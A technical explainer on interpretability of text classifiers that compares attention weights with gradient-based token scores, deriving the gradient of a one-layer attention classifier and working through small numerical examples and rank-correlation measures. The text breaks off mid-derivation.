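# Do attention weights agree with gradient-based token scores in text classifiers?

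## Attention weights, gradient scores and how their agreement is measured

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. Many neural classifiers contain an attention mechanism, which takes a weighted average over the words of the text. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which makes it easy to colour each word by its weight and present the picture as an explanation of the label. Researchers still use attention weights as explanations. *AttentionDep* (2025), for example, explains its ratings of depression severity by the attention weights on words and word pairs in a post, though it acknowledges that there is only weak consensus on whether such weights show importance.

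The gradient provides another score for each word. A network represents a word as a list of numbers, and the gradient of the output measures how fast the output changes when those numbers change slightly. The prediction is more sensitive to words with larger gradients. Attention weights and gradients thus give two rankings of the same words. Whether the two rankings agree depends on the architecture, but also on which gradient score one picks and how one measures agreement.

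### From a sentence to an output

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the review "slow but superb film", each word is one token. The model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the vector for the token at position $t$ is its embedding $e_t$. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, also add a vector that encodes the position.

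Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a very small classifier that still has transformer-style attention. It uses a special token, [CLS], whose job is to collect information for the label. Learned matrices turn the embedding of [CLS] into a query $q$, and turn each token's embedding into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The query and the keys settle how much weight each token gets. The values are what the model then averages. The dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of their dimension, is the attention logit $a_t$, and the softmax function turns the logits into attention weights:

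$$a_t = \frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(a_t)}{\sum_s \exp(a_s)}.$$

A final linear layer $W_\ell$ maps the weighted sum of the values to a single number $f$. Because that layer is linear, one can move it inside the sum:

$$f = W_\ell \sum_t \alpha_t v_t = \sum_t \alpha_t f_t, \qquad f_t = W_\ell v_t.$$

The token readout $f_t$ is what the output $f$ would be if all the attention went to token $t$. The label is positive if $f > 0$.

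Some made-up numbers help. Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, and the learned matrices happen to make the first coordinate the attention logit and the second the token readout. (The [CLS] token itself stays out of the average, to keep the arithmetic short.)

| Token | Attention logit $a_t$ | Attention weight $\alpha_t$ | Token readout $f_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.69 | 0.2 | −2 |
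| but | 0 | 0.1 | −1 |
| superb | 1.39 | 0.4 | 3 |
| film | 1.10 | 0.3 | 0 |

The output is $0.2(-2) + 0.1(-1) + 0.4(3) + 0.3(0) = 0.7$, so the classifier labels the review positive. The word "film" has the second-largest weight but a readout of zero.

Older classifiers put an encoder between the embeddings and the attention. In *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), the encoder produces a vector $h_t$ for each position, and the attention averages these vectors. The paper's averaging encoder transforms each word separately, with a linear projection followed by a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), so no word influences another's vector. Its BiLSTM encoder is recurrent and runs over the text in both directions, so each $h_t$ can depend on every word.

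The query also differs. A single input text doesn't supply one, so the model uses a trained vector or no query at all, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) explain in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. The logits in these models usually come from a small network with a tanh function instead of a dot product. The formula $f = \sum_t \alpha_t f_t$ still holds, as long as $f$ is the output before the last squashing function and $f_t$ is the final layer applied to $h_t$.

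### Heads and transformer layers

An attention head is one set of query, key and value matrices, together with the attention weights it produces. Transformer layers run several heads in parallel. According to Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), each layer of the original transformer had 8 heads with keys of 64 numbers, and the vectors passed between layers had 512 numbers. Each layer concatenated the outputs of its heads and multiplied the result by another matrix to produce a vector of 512 numbers.

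Each attention head gives every token a weight, and the weights within a head sum to 1. Getting one score per token therefore requires combining its weights across heads. Lopardo and colleagues consider the average and the maximum over heads, and point out that the two can give very different explanations.

Attention is also only part of a transformer layer. Jurafsky and Martin describe each position as carrying a vector to which the layer's components add their outputs. The attention output is added to this vector through a residual connection instead of replacing it. A two-layer feed-forward network then processes each position separately, using the same parameters for every position, and its output is also added to the vector. Before attention and before the feed-forward network, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation,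 though some versions normalise afterwards. The next layer repeats these steps with its own matrices.

BERT is a stack of such layers in which every position can draw on words to its left and right. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call it the most widely used bidirectional transformer encoder. A BERT-style classifier computes the label from the final vector of [CLS]. The standard smaller version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 144 attention weights from [CLS] to each token. Researchers commonly use only the last layer's weights. *Learning to Explain* (2026) does so, but keeps the 12 heads separate on the grounds that averaging them may lose information.

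### Four scores from one gradient

The gradient of $f$ with respect to an embedding, $\nabla_{e_t} f$, is a vector with one partial derivative per coordinate. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) brought this tool over from computer vision and looked at the absolute derivative of each coordinate. A token attribution, meaning one score per input token for how much it matters to one prediction, requires collapsing the vector to a number. Lopardo and colleagues list four ways:

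- the mean of the coordinates, $\frac{1}{d}\sum_j \partial f/\partial e_{tj}$;
- the L1 norm, $\sum_j |\partial f/\partial e_{tj}|$;
- the L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_j (\partial f/\partial e_{tj})^2}$;
- gradient times embedding, the dot product $e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f$.

Gradient times embedding and the mean of the gradient's components can be positive or negative. The two norms and attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a word that pushes towards the label from one that pushes against it. Some papers use the mean of the absolute values, which ranks tokens identically to the L1 norm because it is the L1 norm divided by the dimension.

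For the four-word review, differentiating $f$ gives:

| Token | $\alpha_t$ | Gradient | Mean | L1 norm | L2 norm | Gradient times embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.2 | (−0.54, 0.20) | −0.17 | 0.74 | 0.58 | −0.77 |
| but | 0.1 | (−0.17, 0.10) | −0.04 | 0.27 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| superb | 0.4 | (0.92, 0.40) | 0.66 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 2.48 |
| film | 0.3 | (−0.21, 0.30) | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.37 | −0.23 |

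"Slow" scores higher than "film" by either norm, though "film" has more attention. The two signed scores disagree about "film", since its mean is slightly positive but its gradient times embedding is negative. Trained models show larger conflicts. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a BERT sentiment classifier, in which the name "eastwood" got the highest score in its sentence from the L2 norm and the lowest from gradient times embedding.

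Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from saliency. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if the input changed. Multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding estimates saliency, which is how much the word contributed to the output.

One can make that precise. On paper, looking up an embedding is a matrix product: write the word as a one-hot vector $x_t$, with a 1 at the word's own vocabulary entry and 0 everywhere else, so that $e_t = \sum_w x_{tw} E_w$, where $E_w$ is the stored vector for entry $w$. Now treat the entries of $x_t$ as real numbers that can vary. By the chain rule,

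$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{tw}} = \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{tj}} \frac{\partial e_{tj}}{\partial x_{tw}} = \nabla_{e_t} f \cdot E_w.$$

$E_w$ equals $e_t$ at the word's own entry, so the derivative with respect to this "hot" entry is gradient times embedding. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, use this to interpret the score as a simulated deletion. Changing the hot entry from 1 to 0 removes the word, and a linear approximation of $f$ predicts that the output will drop by $e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f$.

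If a transformer adds a position vector to each word's stored vector, the two versions can differ, because the one-hot derivative involves only the stored vector, whereas Lopardo and colleagues multiply by the whole sum. *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) recommends a separate copy of the embedding for each occurrence of a repeated word, since otherwise their gradients merge.

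Changing $e_t$ affects the output in two ways. It changes what token $t$ contributes to the average, and it changes the attention weights. The full gradient, used in the table above, includes both effects. The detached gradient holds all the attention weights fixed, so it includes only the first.

The other choice is whether to differentiate $f$ or the probability that the model computes from it. In a two-class model with a sigmoid, this choice doesn't affect how tokens rank within a text, because the sigmoid multiplies every token's gradient by the same positive number. With more classes, the ranking can change.

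### Scores from changing the input

Leave-one-out scores a token by deleting it, rerunning the classifier and recording the change in output, $f(x) - f(x_{-t})$, where $x_{-t}$ is the text without token $t$. It needs no derivative. Deleting "superb" from the example rescales the other three weights to 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 and lowers the output from 0.7 to −0.83, so "superb" scores 1.53. The scores for "slow", "but" and "film" are −0.68, −0.19 and −0.30. Gradient times embedding ranks the four words in the same order, but its values differ, as expected of a linear approximation to a nonlinear function. Some researchers replace the embedding with zeros instead of deleting the token, which can give different scores.

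Comparisons often include two other methods, integrated gradients and LIME. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input, such as all zeros, to the real input, then takes the dot product of that average with the difference between the two inputs. LIME removes many random subsets of the words, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on the resulting texts, and uses the linear model's coefficients as scores.

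### Three correlation coefficients

Suppose each token now has an attention weight and one other score. Kendall's $\tau$ goes through all pairs of tokens and asks whether the two scores put the pair in the same order. If they do, the pair is concordant, otherwise discordant, and

$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), with 0 for no association. Four tokens make six pairs. Attention weight and L2 norm agree on five of them and disagree on "slow" and "film", so $\tau = 4/6 \approx 0.67$. Without ties, the share of concordant pairs is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.4 means the scores agree on 70% of pairs.

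Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank. If $d_t$ is the difference between a token's two ranks among $n$ tokens, and there are no ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which comes to 0.8 for the same two columns. Pearson's correlation works on the scores themselves. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, and here it is 0.82.

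The same two columns of scores for one sentence yield 0.67, 0.80 or 0.82 depending on the coefficient, so figures from papers that use different coefficients are not directly comparable. Kendall's $\tau$ and Spearman's $\rho$ depend only on order. A token that scores far above the rest counts no more than one that barely comes first, and swapping two filler words with adjacent ranks lowers the coefficient as much as swapping the top two tokens. Jain and Wallace, who use $\tau$, acknowledge that irrelevant words may add noise to it. Spearman's $\rho$ differs mainly in squaring each token's difference in rank, so large differences lower it disproportionately.

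Pearson's correlation does use the size of the scores, but it has the opposite weakness. One token with a large score on both measures can push the value close to 1, regardless of the other tokens' scores. Pearson's correlation also measures only how close the relation is to a straight line, so two sets of scores that rank the tokens in the same order can have a correlation below 1. Multiplying every score in a text by the same positive number leaves all three coefficients unchanged, so they don't show whether one text has larger gradients than another.

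The sign of the gradient scores can change the measured agreement. In the example, $\tau$ between attention weights and signed gradient times embedding is 0.33, because "slow" drops to last place in the gradient ranking. Taking absolute values first raises $\tau$ to 0.67.

### The 2019 criterion

Jain and Wallace introduced this kind of correlation as a test of whether attention weights are faithful explanations, meaning that they reflect why the model made its prediction. They proposed that if the weights are faithful, one might expect them to correlate with measures of feature importance, including gradient-based ones. They also proposed that different attention weights should lead to different predictions.

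Their procedure settles most of the choices above. For each text, they take the derivative of the output with respect to the 1 in each word's one-hot vector and drop its sign, which gives the absolute value of gradient times embedding. They use the detached gradient, which holds the attention weights fixed at the values shown in the heatmap, so the score measures how the output responds to a small change in a word under those weights. They also compute a leave-one-out score by deleting each word and taking half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities before and after. This score is unsigned too. They then calculate Kendall's $\tau$ between the attention weights and each score, separately for each text.

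Variants of the comparison have also been used outside language. *AttnGen* (2026), a classifier for genomic sequences, checks attention-based importance scores against the L2 norm of the gradient at each position.

Jain and Wallace set no minimum $\tau$ for relying on attention as an explanation. They admit that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

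## The gradient of a one-layer attention classifier

Lopardo and colleagues analyse a small classifier whose gradient can be derived by hand, which shows exactly where the attention weight enters. Their Theorem 4.1 gives the gradient for any number of heads. The model's output is the average of its heads' outputs, so its gradient is the average of their gradients, and it is enough to derive the gradient for one head.

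### Two numbers per token

The model has no ReLU and no residual connection. Lopardo and colleagues tried residual connections and saw no gain in performance. They also set the key, query and value bias vectors to zero, which makes some of the formulas much simpler.

One version of the model, trained on IMDB film reviews, has 128-dimensional embeddings and 64-dimensional keys and values. It takes up to 256 tokens, and shorter reviews are filled out with padding tokens. Padding receives attention in this model, so the weights on the actual words can add up to less than 1, and sums over tokens have to include the padding.

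Every step from an embedding to its attention logit, or to its token readout, is linear. One can collect the matrices in those steps into two vectors:

$$u = W_v^\top W_\ell^\top, \qquad r = \frac{W_k^\top q}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}}.$$

The vector $u$ is the output weights passed back through the value matrix. The vector $r$ is the query passed back through the key matrix and scaled. With zero biases,

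$$f_t = u \cdot e_t, \qquad a_t = r \cdot e_t.$$

So for a given query, the head uses only two numbers computed from each embedding. If $u$ and $r$ are not parallel, a 128-dimensional embedding can move in 126 dimensions without changing this head's output.

### Deriving the gradient

The output is $f = \sum_s \alpha_s f_s$. A small change in $e_t$ changes the readout $f_t$ and the logit $a_t$, and the chain rule adds up the two effects:

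$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \frac{\partial f}{\partial f_t}\, u + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t}\, r.$$

The derivative with respect to the readout is simply $\alpha_t$, because $f_t$ appears once in the average, multiplied by $\alpha_t$.

The logit takes more work, since it affects every attention weight. Write $Z = \sum_s \exp(a_s)$ for the denominator of the softmax. By the quotient rule, raising $a_t$ changes the token's own weight at the rate

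$$\frac{\partial \alpha_t}{\partial a_t} = \frac{\exp(a_t)}{Z} - \frac{\exp(a_t)^2}{Z^2} = \alpha_t(1-\alpha_t),$$

and changes the weight of any other token $s$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial a_t} = -\frac{\exp(a_s)\exp(a_t)}{Z^2} = -\alpha_s\alpha_t.$$

Token $t$ gains weight, and all the others lose some in proportion to what they had. Multiplying each change by the corresponding readout and adding up gives

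$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_t} = \alpha_t f_t - \alpha_t \sum_s \alpha_s f_s = \alpha_t (f_t - f).$$

Putting the two derivatives into the chain rule gives the gradient for one head:

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \big[\, u + (f_t - f)\, r \,\big].$$

Lopardo and colleagues write the same thing with the original matrices:

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}}\, W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big) W_k^\top q.$$

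Since $W_\ell v_t = f_t$ and $W_\ell \sum_s \alpha_s v_s = f$, the two versions are identical. With $K$ heads, each head has its own weights, readouts and vectors $u$ and $r$. The theorem's formula is then the average of the $K$ expressions.

Lopardo and colleagues' proof differentiates the key and value vectors directly instead of first reducing each token to two numbers. One intermediate line contains a slip. As printed, it makes the derivative of $\alpha_t$ zero, because the attention weights inside it sum to 1. The calculation that follows uses the correct factor $\alpha_t - \alpha_t^2$, so the theorem is unaffected. They also checked the theorem numerically, using 80-dimensional embeddings for the illustration.

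Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) had already derived a more general formula in *XAI for Transformers*. They differentiated an attention head that produces an output vector at every position, as the heads of a full transformer do. Each embedding can then affect many output vectors, so their formula sums over all of them. If the classifier uses only the [CLS] output vector, the sum has one term and matches Theorem 4.1.

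### Through the value and through the attention weight

One of the gradient's two terms comes from the token's effect on the output through its value, and the other from its effect through the attention weights.

The term $\alpha_t u$ is the value route. It points in the same direction for every token, and its length is proportional to the token's attention weight. A token with zero attention weight can't affect the output through this route, whatever its readout.

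The term $\alpha_t (f_t - f)\, r$ is the attention route. Extra attention to token $t$ reduces the attention to other tokens, so it raises the output only if the token's readout $f_t$ is higher than the current average $f$. A token with a positive readout below $f$ therefore lowers the output when it receives more attention. If $f_t = f$, this route contributes nothing.

Lopardo and colleagues use nearly this case to show how attention weights and gradient scores can disagree. When a token's value vector is close to the weighted average, its gradient is approximately $\alpha_t u$. The attention weight is positive, but some or all coordinates of $u$ may be negative, so a signed gradient score can be negative. They regard this sign as useful information about the final layer that the attention weights omit. They also argue that the common factor $\alpha_t$ explains some of the correlation between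 attention weights and gradient scores, but caution that this may not hold in deeper models.

*Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) connects the difference $f_t - f$ to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Suppose a system picks token $t$ with probability $\alpha_t$ and receives the reward $f_t$. Its average reward is $f$, so $f_t - f$ is how much better that choice is than average, known in reinforcement learning as its advantage. The paper shows that the gradient for an attention logit has exactly the form of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes a choice more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

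The derivatives with respect to the logits also have to cancel out:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t (f_t - f) = f - f = 0.$$

The derivatives sum to zero because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the attention weights unchanged. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) independently obtains the same derivative and zero sum in a study of how rounding errors disturb the training of large models. One consequence is that shifting all the keys by the same vector doesn't change the exact gradients. Gradient times embedding doesn't have this stability, as the numerical example will show.

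### The extra term for [CLS]

Theorem 4.1 holds the query $q$ fixed. This is correct for ordinary words because the query depends only on the embedding of [CLS]. But changing the embedding of [CLS] changes the query, and therefore the attention logit of every token. Lopardo and colleagues compute the derivative of the query in their proof but don't use it, so their formula is incomplete for [CLS].

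To find the missing part, take the derivative of each logit with respect to the query, which is $k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}$, and multiply it by the effect of that logit on the output. Passing the result back through the query matrix gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}}\, W_q^\top \sum_s \alpha_s (f_s - f)\, k_s.$$

This term has to be added to the formula for the [CLS] embedding. It is the attention-weighted covariance between the readouts and the keys. If tokens with high readouts tend to have keys in one direction, turning the query in that direction moves attention towards them and raises the output.

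The general derivative in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023), a study of how strongly attention can amplify small changes in its input, confirms this. It has one term for the values, one for the keys, and a separate one for the token that supplies the query.

The extra term doesn't contain the factor $\alpha_{\text{CLS}}$, so the [CLS] token can have a large gradient even when it receives hardly any attention. Standard gradient software includes this term automatically, so [CLS] should behave differently from the words when it is ranked with them. Older classifiers with a trained query vector don't have this term, because their query doesn't depend on any token in the text.

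### Gradient times embedding

Lopardo and colleagues define gradient times embedding as a dot product and leave it there. For a single head with zero biases, multiplying it out takes one line, because $e_t \cdot u = f_t$ and $e_t \cdot r = a_t$:

$$e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \big[\, f_t + a_t (f_t - f) \,\big].$$

As before, this applies to every token except [CLS], which has the extra term. If we left the position vector out of the dot product, we would get only the word's share of $f_t$ and $a_t$ inside the brackets.

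The formula still starts with the attention weight $\alpha_t$, but that weight now multiplies a quantity that can be large, small, zero or negative. The formula also contains the logit $a_t$, which can be positive or negative.

A natural question about such scores is whether they add up to the output. If they do, one can read each score as a token's share of the prediction. Ali and colleagues call this property conservation. Summing over the tokens gives

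$$\sum_t e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f = f + \sum_t \alpha_t a_t (f_t - f) = f + \operatorname{Cov}_\alpha(a, f),$$

where $\operatorname{Cov}_\alpha(a, f)$ is the covariance between logits and readouts across tokens, with the attention weights as probabilities. It is positive if the tokens with more attention tend to have higher readouts and negative if they tend to have lower ones. In general it isn't zero, so the scores don't add up to the output.

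Ali and colleagues derive a more general form of this relation and find a second covariance, which comes from the query. In the one-layer classifier, this second covariance is the gradient times embedding of the extra [CLS] term. It equals the covariance above, so the full sum including it is $f + 2\operatorname{Cov}_\alpha(a, f)$.

Stretching all embeddings by 1% shows where the factor of two comes from. The sum of the scores measures how fast the output changes under this stretch. The readouts grow by 1%, which accounts for $f$. The keys also grow by 1%, and so do the logits, which concentrates attention and accounts for one covariance. If [CLS] is stretched too, the query also grows by 1%, and the logits grow by roughly another 1%.

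Biases alter these results slightly. A bias in the values adds a constant to every readout, but that constant is not part of $e_t \cdot u$, so no token's score includes it. A bias in the keys adds the same constant to every logit, which leaves the attention weights unchanged, but $e_t \cdot r$ no longer equals $a_t$.

### Holding the attention weights fixed

The detached gradient keeps only the value route:

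$$\nabla_{e_t}^{\text{detached}} f = \alpha_t u, \qquad e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t}^{\text{detached}} f = \alpha_t f_t.$$

Each score $\alpha_t f_t$ is the token's term in the weighted average that the model computes as its output, so the scores add up to exactly $f$. [CLS] no longer needs special treatment either, because holding the weights fixed removes the query's effect on the output.

With one head, any norm of the detached gradient is $\alpha_t$ times a constant that is the same for every token, so it ranks the tokens exactly as attention does, and comparing the two would be pointless. Jain and Wallace's score, which isn't a norm, ranks the tokens in this model by $\alpha_t |f_t|$, so it can disagree with attention because of the readout.

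Whether to detach the attention weights depends on the question. Detaching suits a test of one particular heatmap but, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, it treats attention as a separate input that doesn't depend on the text. The full gradient describes how the output would change if a word changed slightly. Some words matter mainly because they draw attention away from other words, and the detached gradient leaves out that effect.

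Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about how transformers work, face the same trade-off. They build attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a language model affect one another. They freeze the attention patterns to make these interactions linear, so that the effect of one feature on another is well defined. They admit that the graphs are missing key information because this approach ignores why the model has those attention patterns.

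*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) confirms the additive property in much larger networks. The paper detaches the softmax in every attention block, along with the nonlinear parts of the normalisation layers and activation functions. This leaves the network's output unchanged but makes the network act as a linear map for a given input. Multiplying the detached derivatives by the input embeddings reproduced the output almost exactly in several model families.

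Scores that add up correctly may still fail to identify the words that matter. Ali and colleagues tested this on transformer classifiers by replacing all the words of a text with a placeholder, restoring them from the highest score to the lowest, and measuring the probability of the correct class along the way. A good score should raise that probability early. They summarised each run by the area under the curve, and compared ordinary gradient times embedding with a version that detaches the attention weights.

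Detaching the attention weights improved the result slightly on six of seven text datasets, by 0.003 to 0.025. On the SST-2 film reviews, for example, the area rose from 0.847 to 0.855, while on IMDB it fell from 0.920 to 0.911. The model recomputed its attention each time a word returned, so the design of the test didn't favour the detached score. This is modest evidence for detaching, and it comes from transformers, where a gradient passes through much more than one attention head.

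### A five-token example

The following made-up example has five tokens. Each token's embedding has two coordinates, the readout and the logit, so $e_t = (f_t, a_t)$, with $u = (1, 0)$ and $r = (0, 1)$. The logits are $a_t = \ln(\alpha_t / 0.08)$, which gives "the" a logit of zero. The [CLS] token supplies the query but is not included in the average, and there is no padding.

| Token | $\alpha_t$ | $f_t$ | $a_t$ | Full gradient | L2 norm | Full gradient times embedding | Detached gradient times embedding |
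|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | (0.080, −0.035) | 0.087 | 0 | 0 |
| plot | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.63 | (0.150, −0.036) | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| dull | 0.40 | −1 | 1.61 | (0.400, −0.576) | 0.701 | −1.33 | −0.40 |
| neat | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.41 | (0.120, 0.007) | 0.120 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| superb | 0.25 | 3 | 1.14 | (0.250, 0.640) | 0.687 | 1.48 | 0.75 |

The output is $f = 0 + 0.03 - 0.40 + 0.06 + 0.75 = 0.44$, so the classifier labels the text positive. In the row for "dull", the readout is 1.44 below the output, so the gradient is $0.40 \times (1, -1.44) = (0.40, -0.576)$. The second coordinate is the derivative with respect to the token's logit, so raising that logit by 0.1 should lower the output by about 0.0576. Recomputing the softmax gives a drop of 0.0581.

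Because $u$ and $r$ are orthogonal unit vectors, the L2 norm is $\alpha_t \sqrt{1 + (f_t - f)^2}$. It ranks the tokens, from highest to lowest, as "dull", "superb", "plot", "neat", "the". The attention weights give the same order, so all ten pairs are concordant and Kendall's $\tau$ is 1. "Dull" has 60% more attention than "superb" but a norm only 2% larger, because the readout of "superb" is much further from the output.

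Ranked by the absolute value of the full gradient times embedding, the tokens are "superb", "dull", "neat", "plot", "the". The pairs "dull" and "superb", and "plot" and "neat", are now discordant, and the other eight pairs agree, so $\tau = (8-2)/10 = 0.6$. "Plot" has more attention than "neat" but a smaller readout. Its readout is also below the output, so the contribution through the attention route cancels most of the contribution through its value.

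With the signs kept, the order becomes "superb", "neat", "plot", "the", "dull". "Dull", which has the most attention, is now last, so all four pairs that contain it are discordant. The pair "plot" and "neat" is also discordant. The other five pairs are concordant, so $\tau = 0$.

"Dull" alone accounts for the fall from 0.6 to 0, because restoring the signs doesn't change the order of the other four tokens. Without "dull", five of the six remaining pairs are concordant, so $\tau = 4/6 \approx 0.67$ with or without the signs. Attention, the norm and the signed score all indicate that "dull" strongly influences this output, but only the signed score can show that the influence is negative. A rank correlation counts that negative influence as the greatest possible disagreement.

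The full gradient also makes the score of "dull" more extreme. The attention route adds −0.93 to the value route's −0.40 because the word has a large logit and a readout far below the output. In this example the detached scores rank the tokens in the same order as the full scores, so $\tau$ is again 0.6 for absolute scores and 0 for signed scores.

The detached scores add up to 0.44, which is the output. The full scores add up to only 0.22 because the covariance is −0.22. The covariance is negative because the word with the most attention has the lowest readout. [CLS] would also get a score of −0.22 from its effect on the query, which would bring the total to nearly zero even though the classifier labels the text positive.

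The full score also depends on the arbitrary choice to give "the" a logit of zero in the example. Adding 1 to the second coordinate of all five embeddings leaves the attention weights, the output and the gradients unchanged, but it adds $\alpha_t(f_t - f)$ to each token's full gradient-times-embedding score. The score of "the" changes from 0 to −0.035 and that of "plot" from 0.007 to −0.029, so "the" now ranks above "plot" by absolute value and $\tau$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The gradient norms and the detached scores don't change.

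Gradient times embedding estimates the effect of setting a token's embedding to all zeros. A token with a zero embedding has a readout of 0 and a logit of 0, but it still takes a share of the attention. The size of that share depends on the other logits, and therefore on where their zero point lies. With the original embeddings, gradient times embedding gives "dull" an estimated score of −1.33, while setting its embedding to zeros gives an exact score of −0.80.

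Deleting a token is a different operation, because then it takes no attention at all. If the other logits and readouts stay the same, each remaining weight becomes $\alpha_s/(1-\alpha_t)$, and the leave-one-out score is

$$f(x) - f(x_{-t}) = f - \frac{f - \alpha_t f_t}{1-\alpha_t} = \frac{\alpha_t (f_t - f)}{1 - \alpha_t}.$$

The numerator is the derivative with respect to the token's logit, which makes sense because deleting a token has the same effect as lowering its logit without limit. The scores are −0.96 for "dull", 0.85 for "superb", −0.042 for "plot", −0.038 for "the" and 0.008 for "neat". Ranking the tokens by absolute score puts only one pair, "neat" and "the", in the opposite order from attention, so $\tau$ is 0.8. "Neat" ranks last because its readout of 0.5 is so close to the output of 0.44 that removing it barely changes the output.

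## When a shared factor makes the two scores correlate

The attention weight $\alpha_t$ is a factor in every word's gradient. Lopardo and colleagues argue from this that the gradient is, to a first-order approximation, linear in the attention weights. They conclude that attention averaged over heads correlates with the mean and the L1 norm of the gradient. They say the same doesn't hold for the L2 norm, or for the maximum attention over heads.

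They don't report how strongly attention and gradient scores correlate over a dataset, so their claim is based on the formula. The sentence they use to illustrate the different scores gives it little support, because average and maximum attention both rank "popular" as the most important word and none of the gradient scores do.

Their conclusion is partly right, but the linear approximation isn't what makes it right.

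### Testing the linear approximation

For one head, the exact gradient splits into two terms:

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t (u + f_t\, r) \;-\; \alpha_t f\, r, \qquad f = \sum_s \alpha_s f_s.$$

Lopardo and colleagues don't say which terms their approximation drops. Presumably it drops $\alpha_t f\, r$, which contains the products $\alpha_t \alpha_s$ of two attention weights. These products are tiny. For example, if 100 tokens share the attention equally, each weight is 1/100 and each product is 1/10,000.

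But these 100 products add up to $\alpha_t f$. Since $f$ is an average of the readouts, it can easily be as large as a typical readout. The dropped term can then be as large as the term $\alpha_t f_t\, r$ that the approximation keeps.

Suppose every token has a readout of 2. Moving attention from one token to another then changes nothing, and the exact gradient is $\alpha_t u$. The approximation gives $\alpha_t(u + 2r)$, which includes an effect of attention that doesn't exist. The approximation works well only when $f$ is small compared with the readouts, for example because positive and negative words nearly cancel. It therefore tends to be worst for texts the classifier labels most confidently.

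The approximation can also change the ranking. In the earlier five-token example, it gives L2 norms of 0.79 for "superb" and 0.57 for "dull", whereas the exact norms are 0.69 and 0.70. Kendall's $\tau$ with attention falls from 1 to 0.8.

Fortunately, the argument doesn't need the approximation. The correlation compares tokens within one text, and $f$ is the same number for all of them. So one can write the exact gradient as

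$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\, g_t, \qquad g_t = u + (f_t - f)\, r.$$

Multiplying a vector by a positive number multiplies every norm of the vector by that number, so $\|\nabla_{e_t} f\|_1 = \alpha_t \|g_t\|_1$ and $\|\nabla_{e_t} f\|_2 = \alpha_t \|g_t\|_2$. With one head, there is no reason for attention to correlate with the L1 norm but not the L2 norm.

The L1 and L2 norms of the gradient usually rank tokens similarly. If a gradient's 128 coordinates behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the ratio of the two norms varies by only about 2% between gradients. With one head, the maximum attention over heads equals the average.

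The mean of the gradient's coordinates is a different matter. Writing $\bar u$ and $\bar r$ for the means of the coordinates of $u$ and $r$, the mean score is

$$\alpha_t \big[\, \bar u + (f_t - f)\, \bar r \,\big].$$

If $\bar u$ is negative and $\bar r$ is close to zero, the score is roughly a negative constant times $\alpha_t$. The token with the most attention then gets the lowest score. Applying a decreasing function to one of two variables reverses the sign of Kendall's $\tau$ (*The optimality of word lengths. Theoretical foundations and an empirical study*, 2022), so here $\tau$ would be close to −1.

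The sign of this correlation is arbitrary. If we multiply all of a trained model's input vectors by −1, including the position vectors, and do the same to the key, query and value matrices, the minus signs cancel. The new model has the same attention weights and gives the same output for every text. Both norms and gradient times embedding also stay the same, but every coordinate of the gradient changes sign, so a $\tau$ of 0.5 between attention and the mean score becomes −0.5. The formula therefore can't guarantee a positive correlation with the mean score.

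### How much the other factor varies

The shared factor $\alpha_t$ doesn't guarantee that a norm agrees with attention either. A token's score is $\alpha_t c_t$, where $c_t = \|g_t\|_2$ for the L2 norm. The two rankings are identical if $c_t$ is the same for every token, but if $c_t$ varies a lot, a token with a low attention weight can outrank one with a high weight.

If token $t$ has more attention than token $s$, the gradient score reverses their order exactly when $c_s / c_t$ is larger than $\alpha_t / \alpha_s$. In the five-token example, "dull" and "superb" barely keep their order, since $c_s / c_t$ is 1.57 and $\alpha_t / \alpha_s$ is 1.6.

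Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since $\alpha_t = \exp(a_t)/Z$, where $Z$ is the denominator of the softmax,

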